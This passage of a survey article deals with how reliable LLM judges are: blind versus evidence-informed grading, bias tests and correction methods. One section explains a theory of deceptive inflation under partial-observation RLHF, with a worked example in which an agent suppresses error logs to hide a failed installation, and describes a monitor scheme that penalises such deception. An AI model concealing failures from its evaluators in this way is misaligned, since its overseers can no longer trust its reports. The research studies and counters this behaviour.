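Fiedler proposes measuring recall minus the false-positive rate separately for each model and reporting the difference between models with a confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, using the same error rates for every model is hard to defend. An interval that includes zero doesn't show that shared rates are safe to use. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost tied, at 0.738 and 0.735, and the intervals included zero, yet the correction based on shared rates still put Gemma clearly behind.

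The method that did best in these tests, PPI++, starts from human labels for each model:

estimate = average human label + λ × (judge's average on the test answers − judge's average on the labelled answers)

The weight λ depends on how informative the judge is. If the judge is useless, λ falls to zero and the estimate is the plain average of the human labels, so the method doesn't magnify noise as the standard correction does. On the biology questions, the method ranked the two models correctly but put the gap at 15 points rather than 5. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* proposes a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate instead. All of these methods need some labels from people who have seen the evidence, and a judge can replace only a limited number of those labels.

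### Training against what the evaluator sees

So far the systems have stayed the same while the judge graded them, but developers also train models on such scores, which changes the outputs. System Z had the highest score because every answer cited a figure. Training that rewards the score will tend to produce systems like Z, even if no one intends it.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this in *When Your AIs Deceive You* for reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of a model's outputs, a program infers each output's value from their choices, and further training makes the model produce outputs with higher inferred value. The evaluator in the paper is a person, but the mathematics would also apply to any evaluator, including an automated judge, that rates what it sees by its expected value.

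In their model, an agent produces a sequence of states, s, with a true return G(s), the total reward the evaluator would assign if everything were visible. The evaluator sees only an observation, o, such as a log file. From it the evaluator forms a belief B(s′ | o), the probability that the hidden sequence was s′, and rates the observation by its expected return. The apparent return of a sequence is therefore

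G_obs(s) = sum over s′ of B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

This is the expected quality given the view, with the evaluator's beliefs as the probabilities.

The evaluator prefers one observation to another with a probability that rises with the difference in their expected returns, following a fixed S-shaped curve. If the training program includes this curve, it can calculate the differences from the choice frequencies. The program treats the evaluator as having seen everything, so with unlimited comparisons it recovers the apparent return, G_obs, up to a constant, instead of G. Training then favours the policy (the agent's rule for picking actions) with the highest average apparent return.

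Lang and colleagues also prove that the gap would vanish for an ideal evaluator who knows the agent's policy and how the environment works, and who updates beliefs perfectly. Such an evaluator might be wrong about single runs, but the mistakes would average out. The blind judge that knew the rates for system X met these conditions, and its average score for X was correct. Training changes the policy while evaluators' beliefs stay the same, so they no longer meet the conditions.

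### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

For each sequence, the overestimation error E⁺ is the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error E⁻ is the amount by which the apparent return falls short, or zero. Averaging both over everything a policy does gives two ways to compare it with a reference policy:

- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher average apparent return than the reference.
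- A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error and a lower average true return than the reference.

Deceptive inflation means making things look better than they are, while overjustification means giving up real value to prove how good they are. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who uses a whole weekly meeting to review last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next step. Neither definition refers to the agent's intent.

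Their theorem uses the policy with the highest true return as the reference. Suppose this policy doesn't have the highest apparent return, and training finds a policy that does but has a lower true return. Then, compared with the reference, the trained policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. For any policy, averaging the definitions gives

average apparent return − average true return = average E⁺ − average E⁻

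Compared with the reference, the trained policy has a higher apparent return and a lower true one, so the left side is larger for the trained policy. The right side must be larger too, which means

(E⁺ trained − E⁺ reference) + (E⁻ reference − E⁻ trained) > 0

At least one bracket must be positive. If the E⁺ bracket is positive, the trained policy leads to more overestimation and looks better, which is deceptive inflation. If the E⁻ bracket is positive, the trained policy leads to less underestimation and is actually worse, which is overjustification.

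Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate the result quantitatively in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. The evaluation error in the trained policy's favour must exceed the error in the best policy's favour by at least the true return lost in training.

The theorem assumes that the same state always produces the same observation, that the evaluator chooses according to the S-shaped curve, that comparisons are unlimited, and that training finds the policy with the highest apparent return. Real evaluators are less orderly, and Lang and colleagues expect them to cause problems at least as bad. Their model also leaves out agents that report on their own work, because what the evaluator sees depends only on the state of the environment. Training can still find the truly best policy if that policy also looks best, so the theorem doesn't imply that partial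 views always do harm.

### Hiding an installation error

In one of the paper's examples, an agent has installed a graphics driver and can now stop, try to install a second package called CUDA with normal logging, or try to install it with a command that suppresses error messages. The evaluator sees only the log.

Stopping is worth 1 in total. A successful installation is worth 11, a logged failure −4, and a hidden failure −5, because the evaluator dislikes concealment. A hidden failure produces the same log as stopping, which reports only the driver. The evaluator thinks such a log has an even chance of concealing a failure, and so values it at 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2.

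If the installation succeeds half the time, trying it with normal logging has a true return of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4), or 3.5. Hiding errors has a true return of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5), or 3. But the evaluator scores a hidden failure at −2, so hiding errors appears to be worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2), or 4.5.

| Policy | True return, even odds of success | Apparent return | True return, 10% chance of success | Apparent return, suspicious evaluator |
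|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install with errors hidden | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

If the evaluator gives even odds that a log showing only the driver conceals a failure, training selects the policy that hides errors. This is deceptive inflation, because the policy's average overestimation error is 1.5, compared with zero for normal logging. Once the agent always hides its errors, the evaluator's belief is badly wrong, because every log that shows only the driver conceals a failure.

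More suspicion would help here. With these rewards, training picks normal logging once the evaluator puts the probability of a hidden failure above 5/6. But suspicion does harm when stopping is the right thing to do. The last two columns show an installation that succeeds only 10% of the time and an evaluator who is 90% sure that a log with only the driver conceals a failure. Stopping is now the best policy, but the evaluator takes it for a cover-up, so training picks the attempt with normal logging. The agent gives up 3.5 points of true return to show that it has nothing to hide, which is overjustification.

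Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on both versions, with a simulated evaluator, and got these two policies. This confirms the arithmetic in a toy setting with a handful of states, but it doesn't show how often large models trained on partial views end up in either condition. Human evaluators do make mistakes of this kind. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recalls an early experiment in which people watching videos of a simulated robot hand sometimes rewarded it for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball.

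### When the problem can be repaired

An obvious fix is to give the training program information about what the evaluator could see. The program could then account for the evaluator's belief that the ball was in the robot's grip, and attribute the praise to grasping. Lang and colleagues work out when this is enough, assuming that the program has the full sequences and an exact description of the evaluator's beliefs.

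The feedback then reveals the expected return of every observation. What it may not reveal is how that value divides among the sequences that produce the same observation. Suppose someone raised the return of one such sequence and lowered another's so that the expected value stayed the same. The evaluator would make exactly the same choices, and no program could detect the change. The true returns can be recovered, up to a constant that doesn't matter, only if no change of this kind is possible for any reward function defined on the states. In the paper's notation, with **B** for the table of beliefs and **Γ** for the map from rewards to returns, the condition is

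ker **B** ∩ im **Γ** = {0}

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the feedback reveals only the average value of the two kinds of success. A reward function that puts an enormous value on succeeding with errors hidden fits all the evaluator's choices. In the simulation with a 50% chance of success, a program that was given the evaluator's beliefs still learned to hide errors.

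Another example meets the condition. An agent has installed Python and may go on to install NumPy, a package whose installer prints nothing when it succeeds, so a successful installation looks the same as not trying. But the return from not trying can be worked out from other sequences whose logs are unambiguous, and subtracting its share leaves the value of the silent success. When the evaluator's beliefs were known, the simulated agent learned the best policy at both levels of trust that the researchers tried, whereas standard training failed at both. When the condition holds, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

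Nobody can write down an evaluator's beliefs about every possible sequence of states in a real task. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs using a smaller set of features, such as whether the ball is in the hand. The ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs across all observations span every combination of features that can occur. They also show that the program doesn't need the exact belief model if it has one that can represent the true model and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building such a belief model from a large pretrained model, but they haven't tested this.

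Li and colleagues instead add a second model, the monitor, which reads the full record of what the agent did and reports any deception it finds. A fixed verifier checks each report against the record, and the agent loses reward for confirmed deception. They prove that the agent no longer benefits from deception at equilibrium if some truly optimal policy is honest and the expected penalty for every dishonest policy exceeds what that policy gains from the evaluator's partial view. The verifier can be imperfect. If the monitor gains c points for a correct accusation and loses c for a false one, the verifier's average score must stay within c/2 of the correct score, and the penalties must remain large enough despite the verifier's errors.

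In tests with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method reduced deception in role-playing tasks by 26% more than the strongest alternative. It also raised the rate of success without deception by 15.3% on a search task and 39.8% on a shopping task. Its monitor is an informed judge, and the method works only where someone has kept the full record.

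## Experiments that hide the evidence from the judge

Most outputs contain some clue to their own quality, so an experiment is needed to measure how much worse a judge does when it can't see the evidence. In October 2026, Kumar and colleagues published a broad experiment of this kind, which is also the source of the second-floor example.

The experiments used seven public datasets that each included a way to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones: answers written from retrieved passages, claims to check against documents, news summaries, translations, instruction-following tasks, arithmetic problems, and a mixed set of questions, dialogues and summaries. On six of them, the same judge graded each output with and without the source, using prompts that differed only in the block containing the source. The arithmetic problems were used only to test revision. The main judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash.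 Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repeated some of the comparisons.

### With and without the source

The cleanest comparison uses 1,100 claims from eleven fact-checking datasets. Three judges classified whether a document supports each claim, and human labels show directly whether they were right. Their balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the document, a little above chance, and 0.775 to 0.795 with it.

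Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet the three judges' blind scores differed by at most 0.022. This fits the earlier argument that a better model can't recover information it isn't shown, though three judges are too few to establish an upper limit on blind scores.

Gemini with the evidence again beat Opus without it on 300 answers written from retrieved passages, scoring 0.336 to Opus's 0.217. These are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine recall with the share of flagged text that is really faulty. Opus reached 0.476 when it had the passages, so paying for a better judge did help once it could see the evidence.

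These are the main judge's results where a balanced accuracy is available:

| Material | What the blind judge lacked | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from eleven datasets | The document | 0.575 | 0.795 |
| News summaries | The article | 0.565 | 0.769 |
| Answers to questions | The supporting facts | 0.645 | 0.852 |
| Dialogue replies | The supporting facts | 0.614 | 0.639 |
| Summaries of long documents | The document | 0.689 | 0.700 |

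On the news summaries, which supplied the error rates used earlier to correct a flag rate, seeing the article led the judge to flag fewer correct sentences but didn't help it find more errors. The judge flagged 80% of the correct sentences without the article and 31% with it, while its recall fell slightly, from 93% to 84%.

Part of that 80% may come from how Kumar and colleagues combined votes. They ran the judge three times and, on this dataset, counted a complaint if it appeared in any run, which inflates the false positives of a judge that produces many complaints. On the 1,100 claims, they used the majority vote instead, and showing the judge the document still cut false positives from 43% to 15%.

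### Deciding whether a complaint found the error

A judge's written complaints are harder to score than a yes-or-no verdict, because someone has to decide whether a complaint refers to the error that the annotators marked. Kumar and colleagues used two methods. The strict method gives credit when the text the judge quotes overlaps the marked error. The generous method uses a small language model to check whether the complaint identifies the error.

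The main result, from 400 answers with 562 marked errors, depends on the method. Under the generous method, showing the judge the passages raised the share of errors it found from 65% to 91%. Under the strict method, the share fell from 95% to 92%.

The generous method seems closer to the truth. A blind judge that quotes most of an answer will overlap nearly every error in it, whatever it says about the quoted text. But a language model might more readily credit a complaint that sounds well informed, which would favour the informed judge. Kumar and colleagues tested the matching model by pairing complaints with errors from other answers, and it wrongly credited 3 of the 598 pairs. A second model agreed with at least 92% of its decisions on these answers, though it was much stricter on the news summaries, for both blind and informed judges. Nobody read the decisions because the study's protocol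 ruled that out, though one person could have checked a few hundred in a day or two.

The news-summary figures depend on this step, although an earlier run scored by the strict method gave similar ones, 0.59 in the blind condition and 0.79 in the informed condition. The claims, F1 scores, question-and-answer results and revision experiment don't depend on it.

### Where the source barely helped

The gains for the dialogue replies and the summaries of long documents were close to zero and could have been chance. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the length of the documents was the problem, but balanced accuracy on the summaries fell from 0.700 to 0.665 when the judge restated the document first, even though most of the restatements were faithful.

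For translations out of English, showing the judge the original lowered its recall by 7 points for German and 11 for Russian. The paper suggests, without testing the idea, that the original may draw the judge's attention to whether the meaning carried over into a language it reads less well, and away from errors visible in the translation itself.

These cases fit a more general pattern, in which the source tends to help more when the evidence for an error is outside the output. Before scoring, Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 types of error by where the evidence for each one is. Adding the source lowered recall by 10 points on average when all the evidence was in the output, as with a grammatical mistake, and raised it by 21 points when all the evidence was outside. The rank correlation between the location of the evidence and the gain in recall was 0.65. It drops to 0.58 without the two translation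 sets in which the source did harm, so those sets account for some of the pattern.

A blind judge may be adequate for checking grammar, but having it examine the output more closely won't make it adequate for checking facts. The answers were internally consistent but didn't match their sources, and the blind judge's recall fell from 0.65 to 0.30 when the researchers added a check for contradictions within each answer.

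### The wrong document, and a tenth of the right one

An informed judge gets a longer prompt as well as better evidence, and the length alone might change its behaviour. To separate the two effects, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a source of the same kind and length from another item.

| What the judge saw besides the answer | Share of marked errors found | False complaints per faultless answer |
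|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.607 | 12.4 |
| Another item's source | 0.761 | 20.9 |
| The true source | 0.923 | 7.5 |

Going by recall alone, the wrong document would seem to provide about half the benefit of the right one. In fact the judge was just complaining more, and some of the extra complaints happened to land on real errors. A test that counted only the errors found would have missed this. (On the news summaries even a correct reference summary, placed beside the article, undid most of the article's benefit.)

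Irrelevant text did much less damage when the right source was also present. Recall fell from 0.923 to 0.873 when ten unrelated documents surrounded that source.

To test how much of the right source a judge needs, the researchers picked the three source sentences closest to each claim in an answer, which came to 11% of the text. With only those sentences, the judge kept 98% of the recall it had with the whole source (0.908 against 0.927) and made slightly more false complaints, 3.73 per faultless answer against 3.36. With everything except those sentences, it still kept 94% of its recall, but its false complaints nearly tripled. Recall therefore depended little on the closest sentences, which mostly helped the judge clear correct statements, as the article did for the news summaries.

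Requiring the judge to cite a numbered source sentence for every complaint reduced false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 and lowered recall by half a point. All of these comparisons use the generous matching method, and the ones on source quantity come from a single run on 166 answers.

### When hiding the question helped

On the question-and-answer set, a blind judge did better when it couldn't see the question either, though the researchers had expected it to do worse. Its balanced accuracy was 0.645 with the question and 0.790 with the answer alone.

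When the judge could see the question, it flagged 54% of the correct answers. Without the question, it flagged 20%, not far from the 15% it flagged when it had the supporting facts. Kumar and colleagues think the question led the judge to recall an answer of its own and flag anything that differed, but they can't be sure because the two prompts also differed in wording.

A score of 0.790 is odd for a judge that hasn't seen the question, because it can hardly tell whether the reply answers it. The invented answers in this dataset must differ visibly from the correct ones, perhaps by being obviously false or phrased differently. On the answers written from retrieved passages, seeing the question made little difference to recall, which was 0.615 with the question and 0.641 without it.

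### Acting on a blind judge's complaints

Developers often send a judge's criticisms back to the model that wrote the answer and have it try again. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 1,080 responses to instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. The judge listed faults, and the original model revised its response. A program then counted how many requirements the new version met, so a second judge's mistakes couldn't hide the first's.

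| | Instructions: requirements met | Questions: correct answers | Arithmetic: correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld from the blind judge | The whole instruction | The supporting facts | The problem |
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| After a blind judge's report | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| After only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| After an informed judge's report | 88% | 78% | 86% |
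| After a perfect report | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The perfect report came from the checking program or the answer key. For the instruction task, it listed exactly the requirements the response had failed. For the other two tasks, it only marked the answer as wrong.

The fall from 84% to 70%, the study's most striking result, depends heavily on what the judge couldn't see. The judge saw only the response, without the instruction or a list of the kinds of requirement the instruction might contain, so it had to look for faults without knowing what the response was for. The model doing the revision still had the instruction, which is why a bare request to revise could help.

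After the blind judge's reports, the models fixed 90 requirements and broke 331, compared with 98 fixed and 56 broken after the bare request. The judge had wrongly reported 185 of the 331 as faults, and the other 146 broke as side effects of changes made elsewhere. On a subset of 300 responses that went through further rounds, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

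Few deployed judges see so little. A more realistic judge sees the user's request but not the developer's standing instructions. To test this case, the researchers removed requirements such as format, length and keywords from each request before showing it to the judge. Revising with the judge's reports lowered the share of requirements met by 8 points, and two repeat runs gave almost the same loss. On the same responses, a bare request to revise had produced a gain of 6 points. In the question-answering test, the judge also saw the question and lacked only the facts. The system lost about 4 points there, but it lost 3 without a report, so the report may have done no additional harm.

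On arithmetic, by contrast, simply asking the models to revise was the worst option, and they made 69 of 265 correct solutions wrong. A blind judge at least left a solution unchanged when it found no fault.

In another run on the 300 responses, the blind judge's reports led to a 12-point loss, while reports from a judge that saw a random 63% of the requirements led to a 4-point gain, nearly as large as the gain when the judge saw all of them. Acting only on the blind judge's most serious complaint reduced the loss but didn't eliminate it.

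With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, blind reports again lowered the score on all three tasks, though the loss on arithmetic was within the margin of error. Informed reports raised the score on all three by 6 to 16 points, far more than Gemini's informed reports did. The harm from blind feedback looks fairly robust, but the benefit of informed feedback depends a good deal on the judge.

### Predictions and independence

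All three authors work at a company, Hosho, and the judge prompts are available only from them on request. They wrote down 83 predictions before the relevant runs and tested 81. Of these, 32 met the numerical target, and 50 went in the predicted direction. The predictions were kept in a private repository with no outside timestamp, so readers cannot verify their dates. The researchers had also already seen some of the data when they wrote predictions about it, including the blind and informed results on the news summaries.

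Only 32 of the study's 81 predictions held, which is a poor record for its underlying theory, drawn from cybernetics and information theory. Nearly all the predictions about which individual items would gain most from the source failed. The broad predictions, that informed judges would beat blind ones and that acting on blind reports would do harm, mostly held. A company trying to promote its own thesis would be unlikely to publish 49 failed predictions. The gap between blind and informed judges on the 1,100 claims deserves more confidence than any other finding in the study because it is large, needs no matching step and appears in all eleven datasets. Several of the smaller findings come from one run with one judge.

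### Judges without the image

Other researchers have also hidden the evidence from judges, and their results for images conflict. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 11 judges on 180 answers to questions about charts, medical images and pictures that tend to provoke invented details. With the real image, the judges rejected 43% of the wrong answers and 26% of the correct ones. With a blank image instead, they rejected 60% and 54%. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.58 to 0.53, and most of the extra rejections were of correct answers, much as with the news summaries. The questions were hard for these judges even with the real image, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

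A judge shown a blank image may reject an answer because the blank picture doesn't support it, so a blank image isn't quite the same as no image. In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026), four commercial judges changed their verdict 77% of the time when the image was blank and 57% of the time when a wrong image replaced it. Four open-weight judges changed theirs less often for blank images (24%) than for wrong ones (41%). A changed verdict doesn't prove that the judge had been checking the answer against what the picture showed, because the judge may only have noticed that the picture was missing.

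Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, had six judges choose between pairs of answers about images and measured how often they agreed with people's preferences. Removing the image lowered agreement by at most 4 percentage points on either of two benchmarks. GPT-4o's agreement fell from 66.5% to 65.5% on one of them.

This result doesn't really contradict the others, because the task rewards detail. People preferred the more detailed answer in about two thirds of the pairs on that benchmark, and a judge can tell which answer that is without the image. When Zou and colleagues rebalanced the pairs so that the more detailed answer lost half the time, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%, even with the image. The image also made more difference on the pairs where detail was misleading. The judges could often answer the question correctly when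 asked directly, but still chose the wrong answer. They therefore made little use of the image even when they had it, which was hard to notice on a benchmark where the more detailed answer usually wins.

*Fine-MFA* (2026) had a model diagnose why agents that work on screens had failed in 270 recorded runs. In the runs where the diagnosis needed images, hiding the relevant ones cut the model's accuracy at naming the cause from 37% to 30%. Where the text was enough, removing every image made the model better at locating the stage of the failure (53% to 63%) but worse at naming the cause (30% to 25%). In *BrowserArena* (2025), GPT-4o judged which of two web agents had done better. It agreed with people 79% of the time when it had only the written record, and 68% when it also had screen recordings. With only 25 tasks, that difference could be due to chance.

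### Judges without the sound

Judges of speech often do no worse without the audio, mainly because many of them can extract little information from it. *Hearing Between the Lines* (2026) reports that, on two benchmarks of spoken replies, a judge with only the transcripts matched or beat one that heard the recordings. *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation* (2026) asked judges which of eight emotions a recording expressed. The best judge was right 68% of the time, but some did little better than the 12.5% expected from a transcript alone.

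In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), when judges listened to raw audio, their ratings of non-verbal cues such as background sounds had almost no correlation with people's ratings. When the same cues were written into the transcript, for instance as "[laughs]", the correlation often rose above 0.85. This suggests that the judges could use the information only as text, even though it was also in the recording.

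Hiding material that seems irrelevant can lower a judge's agreement with human grading. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) hid the transcript from a judge because the grading rules never mentioned it, and agreement fell from 94% to 90%, a difference of about four of the 93 answers.

### Judges with part of the record

The experiments most similar to Kumar and colleagues' withhold documents from the judge. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three judges grade essays from the Thai bar exam. Withholding the official grading regulation reduced agreement among them from 0.77 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect. The judges clearly used the regulation, but the drop in agreement doesn't show whether their marks became less accurate without it.

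*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) reports a case in which judges did better when they saw less evidence. The judges checked whether an answer about internet standards cited a document that was still in force on a given date. They always saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old document and the newer one. In some conditions they also saw a line from an official-looking record of replacements, from which the researchers had deleted half the entries. If an entry had been deleted, the line said that the old document was in force.

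| Judge | Outdated citations caught from the texts alone, of 24 | Caught with the incomplete record added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

With a correct record, the judges caught nearly every outdated citation, but so would a simple lookup. With gaps in the record, most passed answers they would have caught by reading. The drop in detection recurred when Shah and colleagues deleted a different random half, and also when they limited the line to the true statement that no replacement was on record. In this small test on one collection of documents, a relevant source with a gap made the judges complain too little, the opposite of the wrong-document test, where an unrelated source made a judge complain too much.

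Warning the judges that the record was incomplete restored most of the catches they had lost, for every judge except Gemma. The warning also brought back false alarms, this time about older documents that a newer document had updated but not replaced.

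## Experiments that change the answer and watch the score

The experiments so far changed what the judge could see and kept the answer the same. Researchers also edit the answer, keep everything else the judge sees the same, and check whether the score changes. Some edits should lower the score, and others should not affect it. If nothing else differs, any change in the score beyond the judge's usual variation between runs comes from the edit.

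Most of the early work looked for scores that moved when they shouldn't, which researchers call biases.

### Position and length

In the simplest test, researchers show a judge two answers, then swap their order and ask again. According to Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) in *Reliability without Validity*, the verdict changed on 25% to 50% of pairs in early studies. They tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers and human votes that Zheng and colleagues published in 2023. They measured position bias as how far the share of wins for the answer shown first departs from one half when every pair appears in both orders. The bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Frontier models generally did better than small ones, but GPT-5.4 still had a bias of 0.083.

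Two of the most biased judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also had test-retest reliability above 0.95, so running them again would have given the same biased verdicts.

Position bias also depends on the material. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 0.041 on MT-Bench. On the news summaries in SummEval, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs where the same model's verdict depended on the order. The model chose the second summary in both orders for 794 of these pairs, and the first in both orders for one. Order can matter even when a judge grades a single answer. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that judges choosing a score from a rubric favour options in certain positions in the list. Using a few random orders of the options reduces this error for most models.

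Norman and colleagues found almost no sign that judges favour longer answers, which had looked like a serious problem in 2023. In all 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. This is hard to reconcile with other findings about MT-Bench. The judges agreed with the human votes on 79% to 85% of pairs that had a clear winner, and a program that uses only surface features can predict about two thirds of those votes, as described below. If the votes lean towards longer answers, verdicts that match them should too. Perhaps the program relies on features other than length. The result also comes from one grading prompt on one benchmark. A correlation can't separate a preference for length from longer answers being better, but an experiment that pads answers without adding content can.

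### A judge's own answers

Early studies also found that models favour their own output. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes later work suggesting that this may be part of a wider preference for familiar wording, meaning text the judge model can easily predict.

Recent studies still find the effect. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. Every judge favoured its own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other judges did.

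A judge may choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right, rather than because it favours itself. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions where the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior. The researchers replaced that answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer and asked the judge to vote again. On a reading-comprehension test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own inferior answers an average vote probability of 35.3%, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave the substitutes.

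Roytburg and colleagues applied this check to the experiments of four earlier papers. It removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the results remained statistically significant. So the effect is real for some judges but much smaller than it looked. The medical study compares different judges on the same answer, which doesn't rule out that a judge may rank its own answer highly because it makes the same mistakes when judging as it did when answering.

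### Biases that missing evidence could worsen

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that position bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality. Two answers that differ only in a fact the judge can't check will look equally good to it, so their order may matter more. Self-preference could also grow, because a judge without the evidence has to rely on its priors, which its own answer probably reflects. Length and style may carry more weight too, since they are still visible.

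Whether these biases change when a judge can see the evidence is mostly untested. The studies of position bias above did not compare judges with and without the evidence. For self-preference, the closest test is *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), in which vision judges graded answers about images with and without a reference answer, which is not the same as with and without the image. The judges favoured their own answers in both conditions, and adding the reference significantly changed the size of that preference in most cases.

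Only one experiment has directly tested whether a judge's bias gets worse when the evidence is missing. When Zou and colleagues removed the image, their judges' bias towards the more detailed answer grew by up to 18.6 percentage points.

### Stability and response

A judge could be free of all these biases and still be useless. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, therefore measure two things:

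- Stability, S, is the share of harmless edits after which the judge's verdict stays the same.
- Response, R, is the share of edits that matter after which the verdict changes.

Neither stability nor response is enough alone, and averaging them doesn't help. A judge that gives every answer the same verdict has perfect stability and no response, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has the reverse, so both would average 0.5.

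Chen and colleagues tested whether judges notice when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. An edit to a claim such as "the method may improve performance in this basin" could widen its scope to all basins, or strengthen its commitment so that the method "substantially and consistently" improves performance. One model made the edits and a model from another family checked them. Three people who didn't know which sentence was the original then decided whether either claimed more than the evidence supported. They agreed on 85% of paired judgments, and 246 of the 288 edits meant to matter passed.

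Seven judges from other model families graded the sentences on a numerical scale. Chen and colleagues set each judge's cut-off so that its verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of the harmless edits. At those cut-offs, average stability was 0.945 and average response was 0.319, which means the judges missed about two thirds of the changes that mattered.

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts that changed |
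|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Yes | 44.5% |
| Conditions removed | Yes | 37.9% |
| Unsupported intensifier added | Yes | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | Yes | 21.0% |
| Clauses reordered | No | 8.4% |
| More formal wording | No | 5.3% |
| Formatting changed | No | 2.9% |

All seven judges responded more to wider scope than to stronger commitment, with an average of 0.383 versus 0.262. One possible reason is that deleting "may" leaves a fluent sentence with no sign that a word is missing.

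All seven judges are among their makers' smaller or cheaper models, and their responses varied a lot, with 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout. A stronger judge might therefore do much better. The paper includes the prompts for making and checking the edits but not the one for judging, and it doesn't state whether the judges saw the evidence behind each claim. If they didn't, the missing evidence may explain part of the low response.

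The stability figure also doesn't measure the effect of length. Chen and colleagues had planned two harmless edits that lengthened the sentence, but the human readers couldn't agree that the edits were harmless. The editing model had added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. Even after a filter removed such phrases, one reader still thought that describing a thing more precisely changed the claim.

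Voting among several judges should, on this account, raise stability without necessarily raising response. The paper makes that prediction but hasn't tested it.

### Labels that surface form can predict

Judges miss a lot yet agree well with human labels, and the labels themselves may be part of the reason. Chen and colleagues gave simple classifiers no evidence and trained them only on surface features of pairs of answers: length, punctuation, counts of hedging words and short runs of characters.

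| Label set | Preferred answers predicted from surface form |
|---|---|
| MT-Bench, human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |

The paper gives a range of 55% to 67% for five public sets, where chance is 50%. But the fifth set, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single answers, so it has no comparable figure.

RewardBench limited the length of preferred answers to try to keep longer answers from having an advantage. In the released set, always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. This rule comes closest to chance on RM-Bench, which presents each pair in several styles.

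A blind judge has access to everything the classifiers used, so some of its agreement with labels like RewardBench's would have come without any checking of facts. The classifiers' results don't show that good judges rely only on surface form, since judges in the tests by Norman and colleagues matched 83% to 96% of RewardBench's labels, far more than the classifiers did. The labels could also still be right, because better answers may tend to be better presented, as in the student essays described earlier.

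### Judges that prefer detail to accuracy

Zou and colleagues tested judges on pairs of answers about images and found that the judges made little use of the image even when they had it. They call the main problem informativeness bias, which they measure as the judge's accuracy when people preferred the more detailed answer minus its accuracy when people preferred the less detailed one. GPT-4o was right on 85.3% of the first group and 26.3% of the second, a bias of 59 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bias of 40.6 points.

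A preference for length explains only part of this bias. Zou and colleagues padded the shorter answer with repetition and wordy phrasing, but no new information, until its length was within five words of the longer one's. GPT-4o's bias fell to 44.6 points, about three quarters of its original size.

Judges sometimes choose detailed answers that they can recognise as wrong. In one example, the question was the name of a park in a picture. One answer gave an invented name and claimed that it was carved on a bench. The other correctly explained that the picture doesn't show the name. The model chose the invented name as a judge, although it replied that the name wasn't visible when asked the question directly. Zou and colleagues give several such cases but don't count how often this happens, so it is unclear how much of the 59-point bias it explains. The measure also assumes that people who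 chose the less detailed answer did so because it was more accurate.

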